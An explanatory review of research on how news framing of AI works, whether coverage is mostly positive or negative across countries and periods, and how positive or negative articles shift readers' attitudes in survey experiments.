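# How news coverage of AI affects public attitudes: what studies find about positive and negative portrayals

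## What is a news frame, and how could it change opinion about AI?

Journalists sometimes describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology that will cure diseases and make work easier, and sometimes as one that will destroy jobs or escape human control. Researchers in communication and political science study whether these portrayals change what people believe about AI and which policies they support. Most of them use the concept of a frame, which is the choice of what to include and emphasize in a story. That choice suggests what an issue is about and how to judge it.

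An invented example shows how much a writer can do with stress alone. A hospital has bought an AI program that reads lung scans. In a trial on 10,000 scans, the program found 60 cancers that the hospital's radiologists had overlooked, and missed 15 that they caught. The hospital will leave 12 of its 40 radiology posts unfilled. The law does not yet settle who is liable for the program's mistakes. One reporter writes:

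> *AI finds 60 cancers that doctors missed.* Lung patients have a new safeguard. In a trial on 10,000 scans, an AI program found 60 cancers that the hospital's radiologists had overlooked, though it missed 15 that they caught. The hospital will leave 12 of its 40 radiology posts unfilled. The law does not yet settle who is liable for the program's mistakes.

Another reporter, working from the same notes, writes:

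> *Hospital turns to AI for cancer scans as 12 posts go.* The law does not yet settle who is responsible when a computer misses a tumour. In a trial on 10,000 scans, the hospital's new AI program missed 15 cancers that radiologists caught. The hospital will nonetheless leave 12 of its 40 radiology posts unfilled. In the trial, the program also found 60 cancers that the radiologists had missed.

Both reporters give every fact accurately. Their stories differ in the headline, the order of the facts, and a few small words such as "though" and "nonetheless".

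Research on AI coverage relies on two older definitions of framing, both quoted in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021). In 1987 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani defined a frame as a "central organizing idea or story line" that gives meaning to events and suggests what a controversy is about. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, but need not do all four in any one text.

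Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social*, used Entman's four functions to code stories from 2019 and 2020 about AI that screens for disease. In the typical story, the problem was a common and deadly illness. The cause was current screening practice, which reporters called slow, manual or subjective. The implied judgement was that AI is good, or at least inevitable, and the remedy was the product the story was about.

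What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it emphasises. Entman cites American news before the 1991 Gulf War, which presented the choice as immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war. The coverage rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so few people could come to favour it. In the hospital example, neither reporter mentions using the program and keeping all 40 radiologists.

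A news frame does not necessarily change readers' opinions. Entman points out that readers interpret a text through ideas they already hold. They may overlook something the writer stressed, or focus on a remark in an obscure paragraph because it fits what they already think. Researchers therefore need to test whether a frame affects readers, as well as identify it in the news.

### What counts as framing

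The hospital stories use emphasis framing, in which each writer stresses some considerations over others so that readers give them more weight. Psychologists also study equivalency framing, in which the writer states the same fact in two ways, such as "the program catches 90 tumours in 100" and "the program misses 10 tumours in 100".

The best-known experiment on equivalency framing, which Entman retells, is by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Subjects imagined a disease that threatened 600 people. They chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of them. Other subjects saw the same options described by the number of deaths. Only 22% of them chose the certain programme, under which 400 people would die.

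People who change their answer between those two descriptions are being inconsistent, since only the wording has changed. The inconsistency is less clear with emphasis framing. Entman cites American survey research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Both considerations are relevant, so a person can sensibly answer differently after being reminded of one or the other. Entman concludes that if three ways of framing an issue produce 40%, 50% and 60% approval, there is no agreed way to say which figure is the public's real opinion.

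Agenda-setting is a different kind of media influence that affects which issues people think about. Marks et al. (2007), in *Mass media framing of biotechnology*, use the term for the process by which news media define which hazards concern the public. Summing up the early research, Perko, Turcanu and Gennen (2012) note in *Media reporting and changes in public opinion after Fukushima* that audiences come to regard a topic as important when media report heavily on it. A month of heavy AI coverage could lead people to rank AI higher among national problems without making them like it more or less.

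Framing also differs, in theory, from persuasion by new information. Learning that the program found 60 overlooked cancers gives a reader a new reason to approve of it, whereas a frame leads a reader who already knew this to think about it more. News articles nearly always inform and frame at the same time.

### How stress could turn into opinion

In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman set out the usual three-step account of how a frame changes opinion. First, a consideration must be available, meaning that the reader has it stored in memory and understands it. Someone who has never connected AI with employment cannot weigh its effect on jobs against its uses in medicine until a writer makes the connection. Second, the consideration must come to mind when the reader makes a judgement, which is more likely if they have encountered it recently or often. Third, it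 must seem applicable. A reader answering a question about using AI on lung scans might remember killer robots from a film but dismiss them as irrelevant.

Some frames fail at the last step. Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, describes two attempts to frame global warming. The biologist E. O. Wilson presented care for nature as a religious and moral duty, and convinced many religious leaders that the subject concerned their own faith. Other advocates likened the distortion of climate science to the Bush administration's case for war in Iraq. The comparison stirred liberals, but many other Americans rejected it on partisan grounds or ignored it.

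Chong and Druckman express the result as a sum. A person's attitude to AI is the total of their evaluations of it on each consideration, each multiplied by a weight:

attitude = (weight 1 × evaluation 1) + (weight 2 × evaluation 2) + …

The weights add up to 1. Suppose a reader rates AI at +2 for what it does for medicine and −2 for what it does to jobs. With equal weights, the two ratings cancel out and the overall attitude is 0. A story that stresses medicine might raise the weight on medicine to 0.7 and lower the weight on jobs to 0.3. The attitude then rises to +0.8, even though neither rating has changed.

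| | Medicine | Jobs | Attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reading | 0.5 × (+2) | 0.5 × (−2) | 0 |
| After a story that stresses medicine | 0.7 × (+2) | 0.3 × (−2) | +0.8 |
| After a story that stresses jobs | 0.3 × (+2) | 0.7 × (−2) | −0.8 |
| After new information that improves the reader's view of medical AI | 0.5 × (+3) | 0.5 × (−2) | +0.5 |

With two considerations, the shift in attitude equals the change in weight times the gap between the evaluations, here 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A reader who rates AI at +2 on medicine and +1 on jobs has a gap of only 1, so the same story shifts that reader's attitude by only 0.2. Emphasis framing should therefore work best on people who rate AI well on some considerations and badly on others, and hardly at all on those who like or dislike everything about it. If a reader sees both stories, the weights may end up near where they began. Bingaman and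 colleagues cite earlier research on other issues in which competing frames cancelled each other out, though not in every study.

The model is hard to test because researchers usually see only the final attitude. A rise from 0 to +0.8 could come from a change in weights or a change in beliefs, since equal weights and a medicine rating of +3.6 also give +0.8. So when experimenters have people read a whole article and call the result a framing effect, some of it may be ordinary persuasion.

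### Social progress and Pandora's box

Two frames recur in the research on AI. In the social progress frame, AI solves problems and improves lives. In the Pandora's box frame, which researchers also call "Frankenstein's monster" or "runaway science", AI is out of control and leads to disaster. Bingaman and colleagues summarized each frame in one sentence for a survey: AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", or it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity".

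Both frames are older than the present debate. They belong to a list of about eight that, according to Nisbet, began with Gamson and Modigliani's work on nuclear energy and grew through studies of food and medical biotechnology. It also includes frames for economic competition, ethics, scientific uncertainty and public accountability. In *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, Nisbet and Scheufele define the Pandora's box frame as either a call for precaution while there is still time or fatalism, with "no turning back". These two versions could plausibly push readers towards different policies, since regulation makes sense only to someone who thinks it can still work.

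Nuclear power went from one frame to the other. For about two decades, Nisbet writes, its promoters spoke of "atoms for peace" and "electricity too cheap to meter", and presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon presented it as a source of growth. In the mid-1970s consumer advocates began to describe the industry as a powerful special interest, and other critics called it a bad investment. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania happened in 1979, within weeks of the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor meltdown. *Time* magazine put the plant on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare". Nisbet calls such phrases and pictures frame devices because they bring the whole story line to mind at once. A still from the *Terminator* films works the same way in coverage of AI.

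It is hard to know how much framing itself changed public opinion about nuclear power. Reactor accidents gave people new information and a reason to think worse of reactors, however journalists framed the accidents.

Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002), in *Biotechnology and the American Media*, found that American coverage of biotechnology between 1970 and 1999 was overwhelmingly positive and emphasized scientific progress and economic prospects, until the cloning debate of the late 1990s drew more attention to ethics and controversy. A commentator at Big Think predicted that nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the molecular scale, would follow the nuclear pattern, with a dramatic event and popular entertainment turning its promising image into a Pandora's box.

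Nisbet stresses that people can argue for, against or neutrally within any of these frames. For example, an executive who warns that AI could run out of control, and concludes that a careful company like hers should build it first, is using the Pandora's box frame to argue for building AI. Researchers call the direction of a portrayal its valence, which can be positive, negative or neutral towards AI. In most framing experiments about AI, the positive text uses the social progress frame and the negative text uses Pandora's box, which leaves open whether readers react to the story line or simply to praise and blame.

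### Why first-hand knowledge should matter

Bingaman and colleagues expected frames to affect opinions about AI because most people have little first-hand knowledge of science and technology and rely on the media to interpret them. Perko and colleagues make the same point about nuclear energy, which people know from the media and from what politicians and experts say rather than from direct experience.

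Under the weighted sum, a news story should change someone's attitude more if they have few existing thoughts about AI. Suppose a person has one thought about AI, rated +1, and a story adds a second, rated −2. If they give both equal weight, their attitude drops from +1 to −0.5. If they already had nine thoughts rated +1 and weighted all ten equally, the same story would lower their attitude only to +0.7.

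By this reasoning, frames should influence people less as they use AI themselves. A person who drafts letters with a chatbot every week has their own evidence on whether it saves time and how often it makes things up. But drafting letters doesn't show them whether AI will reduce hiring across the economy or whether a future system could escape human control. Personal experience should therefore weaken frames about everyday usefulness sooner and more than frames about remote or society-wide consequences.

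The expectation is reasonable but not established. Chong and Druckman called the evidence on knowledge conflicting, and the mechanism they propose suggests why. A reader who knows nothing about a consideration may not understand a passing reference to it, while a better-informed reader can understand it and give it more weight.

### How researchers measure the effect

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent a text to read before answering questions. With enough respondents, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and interest in technology, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. Comparing readers of a gloomy newspaper with readers of a cheerful one would not isolate the articles' effect, because the two groups chose their newspapers and probably differed beforehand.

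To tell which article changed opinion, many experimenters add a control group that answers the same questions without reading either one. Suppose support for AI averages 4.4 on a seven-point scale after a positive article and 4.1 after a negative one. If the control group also averages 4.4, the negative article caused the whole difference, whereas a control average of 4.1 would mean the positive article did.

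However, control groups are not free of frames. Nisbet argues that there is no such thing as unframed information. In the survey by Bingaman and colleagues, for example, the control group read a definition of AI that included the phrase "computers being able to think for themselves".

One researcher may use a five-point scale and another a seven-point scale, so comparing their results requires a common unit. The standardised effect, or Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If the averages are 4.4 and 4.1 and the standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When d is 0.2 and one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average will be more favourable about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were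 no effect. Bingaman and colleagues, whose respondents each read one sentence in March 2020, measured a d of 0.17 between their two frames. Later experiments have used whole articles.

Chance can produce differences of this size when groups are small. With 500 people in each group and no real effect, d will stay within about 0.12 of zero in 19 experiments out of 20. Researchers would therefore call a measured 0.2 statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. With 100 people in each group, the margin is about 0.28, so a measured 0.2 would not be statistically significant.

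## Is news coverage of AI mostly positive or mostly negative?

Most content analyses have found more favourable than unfavourable coverage of AI. In these studies, people or software systematically code many news items for topic, frame or tone. The main exception to the favourable pattern is North America since 2022, where negative articles seem to outnumber positive ones, and neutral articles outnumber both.

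### From the 1980s to 2021

The longest record comes from a single newspaper, the *New York Times*, where optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over thirty years. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected all of the more than three million articles the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016. They took some 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to rate each one on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic about AI. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was above 3 and as pessimistic if it was below 3.

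Some fears still became more common. The workers also ticked which hopes and concerns each paragraph expressed, and the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Fear of job losses also rose sharply. The hope that AI would make work easier became less common, while hopes for health care increased. Some of these trends rest on few cases. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also accepted a label if one worker in three had ticked it, and when they checked those labels for one concern, military uses, about a fifth were wrong.

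When researchers counted benefits and risks instead of rating optimism, positive coverage led by far less than two or three to one. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), trained students coded 399 articles that five US newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. They found at least one benefit in 52.9% of the articles and at least one risk in 47.6%. Journalists described several of the risks more specifically than any of the benefits. They gave details about misuse, lost jobs and invasions of privacy, but were vague about the threat to human existence.

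In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) analyzed 3,098 articles published between 2010 and May 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. They used software to sort the articles into 14 clusters with similar vocabulary, then named each cluster after its most typical words. For example, they named the cluster with "car", "driving" and "wheel" autonomous vehicles. They call the clusters frames, but most are closer to topics. Knowing that a story is about health care, for instance, doesn't tell you whether the writer treats AI as a promise or a threat.

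The counts do show coverage of risk increasing. Articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. About 55% of all the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. Mentions varied widely by subject, with biased data coming up in 69% of the articles on governance and 11% of those on games.

### What newer studies found

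Coverage continued to become more critical, but slowly. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, scored 14,752 articles from 14 US outlets with LIWC-22, a program that counts words from fixed lists. Paluch preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned tests in advance, and predicted that the tone would become more positive. Instead, it became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year, or about 0.2 standard deviations over seven years, which is a small change.

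Paluch also counted hopeful and fearful words about the future. The balance moved the other way, towards hope, by 0.026 standard deviations a year, mostly because of centrist outlets. Both trends are possible at once because a reporter can describe a lawsuit over AI in gloomy words and still end with a forecast of higher productivity. But Paluch's figures don't show whether the coverage was mostly positive, because they measure change relative to the average article, not how positive that average was.

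*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides the best evidence on differences between countries. It uses 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else, and Piper and Pearman used them for comparison.

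A list of topics would not show why a journalist told a story, so the researchers used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to summarize the moral of each article in one sentence and then reduce that sentence to at most three keywords. Keywords such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability" marked a story as a caution narrative, while keywords such as "progress", "efficiency" and "opportunity" marked it as an innovation narrative. A story could fit both categories or neither.

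The morals of North American stories tended to be about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, and those from the other regions about development, prosperity and cooperation. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral.

The two models also judged whether each article was positive, neutral or negative. They rated 33.1% of the North American AI articles as negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. The regression coefficients that Piper and Pearman publish imply roughly this breakdown:

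| Region | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| China | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| India | 14% | 27% | 58% |
| Middle East | 15% | 28% | 58% |

Piper and Pearman think North American journalists are more likely to be gloomy in general than unusually worried about AI. The North American comparison articles were even more negative, at 40.8%, compared with 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere. When they compared only articles of similar sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0.

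General gloom may not explain so much, for two reasons. An article may be negative because its writer is worried about AI, so holding sentiment constant removes some of the worry that Piper and Pearman set out to measure. The comparison articles would avoid this problem if the models had rated their general tone, but in the sentiment prompts they published, Piper and Pearman asked how the story represents AI. If the models answered that question for articles that barely mention AI, the 40.8% is hard to interpret. The regional difference in coverage of AI itself is better supported. It stayed positive when Piper and Pearman left out any one newspaper, and it appeared with both models.

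*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o found at least one negative impact of AI in 16,312 of them, or 38%. The model then sorted the impacts into categories, and an article could fall into several.

| Category | Share of articles with a negative impact |
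| --- | --- |
| Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Most of the categories describe immediate harms, which AI already causes, although some of the job losses were forecasts. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a catastrophe of similar scale, and Allaham and colleagues also include loss of control and AI-driven war. Fewer than 3% of all the AI articles they collected mentioned such risks. The share of negative articles that mentioned them was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, compared with 6.7% in North America.

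These percentages are approximate. Two people who sorted the same 1,060 impacts agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o often disagreed with them. Allaham and colleagues dropped six of their twelve categories because the model was too unreliable on them. They also lost most of their original articles to paywalls and dead links, so paywalled newspapers are probably under-represented.

### How researchers measure tone

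Suppose a newspaper prints this sentence about the hospital from the previous section:

> The hospital's AI program catches deadly cancers that doctors miss, but the hospital will cut 12 jobs.

The table shows how five methods might rate that as positive or negative towards AI. The scores are invented, but the first, third, fourth and fifth methods follow the procedures of Fast and Horvitz, Chuan and colleagues, and Piper and Pearman, and the second is a simplified version of Paluch's.

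| Method | Question | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd rating | How optimistic is this about AI, from 1 to 5? | Ratings of 4, 4 and 2 average 3.3: optimistic |
| Word list | What share of the words is positive or negative? | None positive, 4 negative out of 17: strongly negative |
| Checklist | Does it mention a benefit? A risk? | Yes to both: mixed |
| Language model, asked about AI | How does the story represent AI? | AI catches cancers, and managers cut jobs: positive |
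| Language model, asked for the moral | What is the lesson? | "Progress should be fair to workers", keyword "fairness": caution |

Four of the sentence's words are negative on the word list ("deadly", "cancers", "miss" and "cut"), but three of them are part of the good news. Removing the mention of job cuts would make the sentence plainly favourable to AI but worsen its score, because three of the remaining ten words would be negative instead of four out of 17.

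Mistakes like this do less harm when researchers track a trend, as long as the mix of subjects stays the same. If journalists wrote more about AI in cancer care, a word list could make coverage appear more negative even though the news was good. Fast and Horvitz paid for human ratings partly because they thought ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture optimism and pessimism.

People understand who did what in a sentence, but they disagree about what matters most. In the example, if one of the two workers who answered 4 had been thinking of the jobs and answered 2, the average would have fallen to 2.7 and the sentence would have counted as pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz report that 70% of their workers agreed on whether an item was optimistic or pessimistic. Trained coders with written rules usually do better, but they are slow, so studies that use them cover hundreds of articles rather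 than tens of thousands.

Language models can analyze whole sentences on that larger scale, but they have biases. When Piper and Pearman gave GPT-4o and Gemini the same articles, GPT-4o's odds of returning a cautionary keyword were about half of Gemini's. Human judges considered most of the keywords relevant (96% for GPT-4o and 82% for Gemini), but that test is lenient, since "progress" and "fairness" are both relevant to the sentence about the hospital.

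Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, tested an older kind of software against human coders on articles published in Swiss, German, British and American newspapers between November 2020 and November 2022. The software identified topics fairly well but was poor at recognising whether a speaker was for or against AI, which a study of tone has to measure. The human coders found mostly favourable positions.

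### Why the answers conflict

Studies disagree partly because they use different methods. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which coverage researchers choose to read and how they count it.

Researchers measuring the tone of coverage must first choose between headlines and full articles. One of the invented hospital stories had the headline "AI finds 60 cancers that doctors missed", but its text also covered the program's own misses and the unfilled posts. A researcher would call the headline positive but would probably call the full text mixed. There has been so much coverage since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 that most analysts have read only headlines or parts of articles, according to Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*. A preprint called *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, for example, covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Headlines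 are useful data because many people read nothing else, but they don't measure the tone of full articles.

Business news is also more favourable than general news. Vicsek and colleagues had students read 208 complete articles from three US newspapers, published between July 2021 and June 2022, and judge whether benefits or costs dominated:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
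| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| All three | 208 | 46% | 37% |

Overall, the articles lean towards benefits, but nearly half of them come from the *Wall Street Journal*. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only about 42% to 40%. Business coverage also leaned towards benefits in the earlier American sample. Among the articles that Chuan and colleagues classed as mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks.

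One reason may be whom reporters quote. In 52 of the 208 articles, Vicsek and colleagues found that every source had a stake in the AI product, such as its developer or seller. Benefits dominated in 71% of those articles, but in only 12% of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake. This does not prove that the sources changed the tone, because a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company. Costs still dominated in 21% of the articles that quoted only interested parties, and a close reading showed that the journalists had added criticism of their own.

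Some news datasets include press releases written by companies. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023 and found a neutral to positive tone overall, with business stories the most positive and stories on regulation and security neutral to negative. The dataset includes 3,076 items from the press release services PR Newswire and Business Wire, about three times as many as from all the national US newspapers in it. Companies use press releases to promote their products, so these items probably make the average tone more positive.

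The country where coverage appears matters at least as much. Middle East AI News, in *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, reports that the media-monitoring company Carma rated 57% of coverage as positive in 12,000 articles from 500 outlets around the world in 2025. That is close to the figures for China, India and the Middle East in Piper and Pearman's data, and more than twice their figure for North America.

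The answer also depends on the period studied, because coverage became more negative overall and its criticisms changed. Vicsek and colleagues studied articles from a year just before ChatGPT's release. The most common complaint, found in 53% of the 208 articles, was that AI did not work well enough, and only five articles raised mass unemployment. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a thesis at Virginia Tech, covers 300 articles that the same three newspapers published in 2024. By then the main fears included lost jobs, disinformation, algorithmic bias, environmental costs and existential risk. Journalists had moved from doubting that AI worked well to worrying about what it could do, a change that a simple tone score would miss because both count as negative.

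Finally, researchers differ over what to do with articles that take no side. Chuan and colleagues sorted their 399 articles into four nearly equal groups:

- benefits only: 96
- risks only: 89
- both: 99
- neither: 115

By these numbers, the positive share of the coverage is 24% if only articles with benefits and no risks count as positive, and 52% if the articles with both or neither are also left out of the total. Fast and Horvitz's ratio similarly leaves out articles with an average rating of exactly 3. A ratio of two or three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one therefore does not mean that two thirds or three quarters of all the articles were optimistic.

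Several of these choices together can double a result. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) found that 19.1% of 91,930 AI articles mentioned a negative impact. In the same team's later study of 27 countries, the figure was 38%. The researchers published the two papers within about a year of each other, so a real change in the news is unlikely to explain most of the difference. For the later paper, they kept only national news outlets, to exclude corporate and technical blogs.

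### What "mostly positive" can mean

Coverage is "mostly positive" if more than half of the articles favour AI. The figures from China, India and the Middle East meet that standard, as does Carma's worldwide figure, but none of the American studies of complete articles clearly does. The older American studies support only the weaker claim that favourable articles outnumbered unfavourable ones, and the data from 2022 to 2024 don't support even that for large North American newspapers. "Mostly negative" would also be wrong, since about two thirds of the North American articles were neutral or positive.

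These counts also give a press release that a few dozen people opened the same weight as a front-page story that a million people read. The average tone of what journalists publish may therefore differ a good deal from the average tone of what the public reads, which none of these researchers measured.

Counting positive and negative articles cannot show whether coverage is too positive or too negative. That would require knowing how favourable an accurate account of AI would be, and people who study AI disagree about that. Vicsek and colleagues found that disappointment was more common than hype in newspaper coverage from 2021 and 2022, but the newspapers may have been accurately describing AI systems that often disappointed.

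A favourable article does not always leave a favourable impression of AI, either. A report that an AI system now writes software faster and more cheaply than people do would count as positive by most of these methods, but a programmer who reads it may want the government to step in.

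## Does a positive or a negative article change what readers think of AI?

It usually does, at least for the few minutes between reading a text and answering questions about it. In experiments, people who read a text praising AI generally end up more favourable towards it than people who read one warning about it. The gap between the groups has ranged from too small to detect to about a fifth of the answer scale. It was largest in an experiment where both texts were entirely one-sided, and there the negative article changed opinion at least twice as much as the positive one.

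### One sentence and a picture

Bingaman and colleagues used the shortest text. In March 2020 they showed 1,936 American adults a definition of AI, either alone or followed by their sentence on social progress, their sentence on Pandora's box, or both. Respondents then said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI. The researchers reversed the scoring of the question about a ban and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

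| Sentence | Average support for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither (control group) | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The only statistically significant difference was the 0.18-point gap between the groups given the two one-sided sentences. Each sentence may still have had an effect of its own. Each group's average differed from the control group's by 0.09 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with fewer than 500 people in most groups, a difference that small could be due to chance. The two groups moved in opposite directions, so the gap between them was twice as large, which was just enough to detect.

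Most respondents also saw pictures of either an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly household robots, or a Terminator and Ultron, the murderous AI from an *Avengers* film. The pictures alone had no detectable effect, but they seemed to matter in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read about social progress next to the smart speaker, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who read about Pandora's box next to the film villains.

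That gap of 0.48 is more than twice the effect of the sentences alone, but it probably overstates what pictures add. It is the difference between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people, and chance alone would typically put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of that many groups. Still, words and pictures matched in both of these groups, as earlier research would predict, and the overall test for a joint effect was significant.

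### A quarter of an article

A longer text does not guarantee a larger effect. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), an earlier experiment, tested four edited versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions on 176 students at an American university. The positive version included about 145 words on better medical treatment and personal meal plans. The negative version included about 145 words on insurers that might charge depressed customers more and employers that might reprimand bored staff. A third version had both passages, and a fourth had neither.

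Which version students read did not detectably change their fear of AI, their view of its safety or its effect on society, or their agreement with seven statements about it. The one exception was that students who read both passages felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that an article is more convincing about the benefits if it also mentions the dangers, but chance explains the result at least as well. The thesis covers about eleven outcomes with three tests each, and at the usual threshold one or two of 33 tests would come out significant even if no frame had any effect.

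The lack of other effects is not strong evidence that articles don't matter, because the experiment was small. With 176 students, it would usually miss any effect below about 0.4 standard deviations, and Bingaman and colleagues' effect was less than half that. Obozintsev also didn't check whether the students had read the article.

The texts were also mild. About three quarters of each one-sided version was identical, including an upbeat ending about limitless possibilities. The negative passage described companies misusing data, not a technology out of control. When Obozintsev asked the students what they thought of when they heard about AI, most described a threat to humanity, often mentioning robots or the *Terminator* films, whichever version they had read. A story about intrusive insurers may not add much to the threats they already had in mind.

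### One paragraph in Germany

More recent experiments also found small effects when most of the text stayed the same across versions. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2025 in which 862 adults in Germany read a news-style article about a chatbot that answers patients' questions. Everyone read that medical staff had preferred the chatbot's answers to doctors' answers in 79% of cases. The article's next paragraph either praised such systems for quick, personal answers and lower costs, or warned of invented facts, poor data protection and unclear liability.

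For two thirds of readers, the researchers then added a paragraph that presented the chatbot either as a precise machine or as a warm conversation partner. Afterwards, all readers rated how much they trusted AI as a source of scientific information, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Silva Luna and colleagues report that the progress paragraph raised trust by 0.43 points compared with the risk paragraph. However, that figure applies only to readers who did not get a description of the chatbot's character. Their published coefficients give the following averages, measured from the group that read the risk paragraph and no description:

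| Description of the chatbot | After the risk paragraph | After the progress paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | +0.43 |
| Precise machine | +0.48 | +0.43 |
| Warm conversation partner | +0.28 | +0.31 |

The frame made almost no difference to readers who got either description, probably because both descriptions, which Silva Luna and colleagues print in full, praise the chatbot. In the machine-like paragraph, it is free of prejudice and tiredness and gives evidence-based answers at any hour. In the human-like one, it listens without judging and makes sensitive subjects easier to discuss. Five of the six versions therefore included at least one paragraph of praise, and readers of those five trusted AI about equally. Only readers who got the warnings with no praise after them trusted it less.

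Averaged over the three rows, the frame made a difference of about 0.14 points. If one paragraph of praise can cancel a paragraph of warnings, a typical news story that mentions both should have little effect in either direction. Bingaman and colleagues' averages are compatible with this, since people who read both of the study's sentences ended up close to the control group.

Silva Luna and colleagues scored each participant's "AI competence" by averaging their attitudes to AI, their knowledge of it and how often they used it. People with higher scores trusted AI much more, but the frame affected them about as much as it affected other participants. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people who know AI well are harder to influence, because the score mixes knowing and using AI with liking it.

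In a second experiment, 868 other people read an article about ChatGPT and labour shortages, again with one paragraph of either praise or warnings. They then chatted with a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces and rated AI as a source of scientific information. The paragraph changed trust by about 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found no direct effect on any other rating. People who read the warnings were somewhat more afraid, and more fearful people gave slightly lower ratings, but this indirect effect lowered trust by only about 0.05 points.

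One explanation is that people got better evidence from a few minutes with a chatbot than from a paragraph in an article. But the subject also changed, and someone worried that ChatGPT will replace teachers could reasonably still trust it to explain a brain implant.

### A whole article

Researchers at Georgia State University tested a much stronger contrast in May 2024. They had 829 American adults read a positive mock news article (426 words) and 877 others read a negative one (405 words). Everyone also read a one-sentence definition of AI, which was all that a control group of 1,330 read.

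The two articles covered the same subjects but reached opposite conclusions. In the positive article, AI tailors lessons to each student, makes diagnoses more accurate and helps the police through facial recognition. In the negative one, students may stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers, while machines make serious errors and surveillance grows.

Respondents answered every question on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference from the control group.

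| Question | Positive article | Negative article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life? (average of five answers) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support the further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No detectable change | +0.31 |
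| Does science overcome problems rather than create new ones? | No detectable change | −0.22 |
| How important is it for the federal government to regulate AI? | No detectable change | +0.21 |

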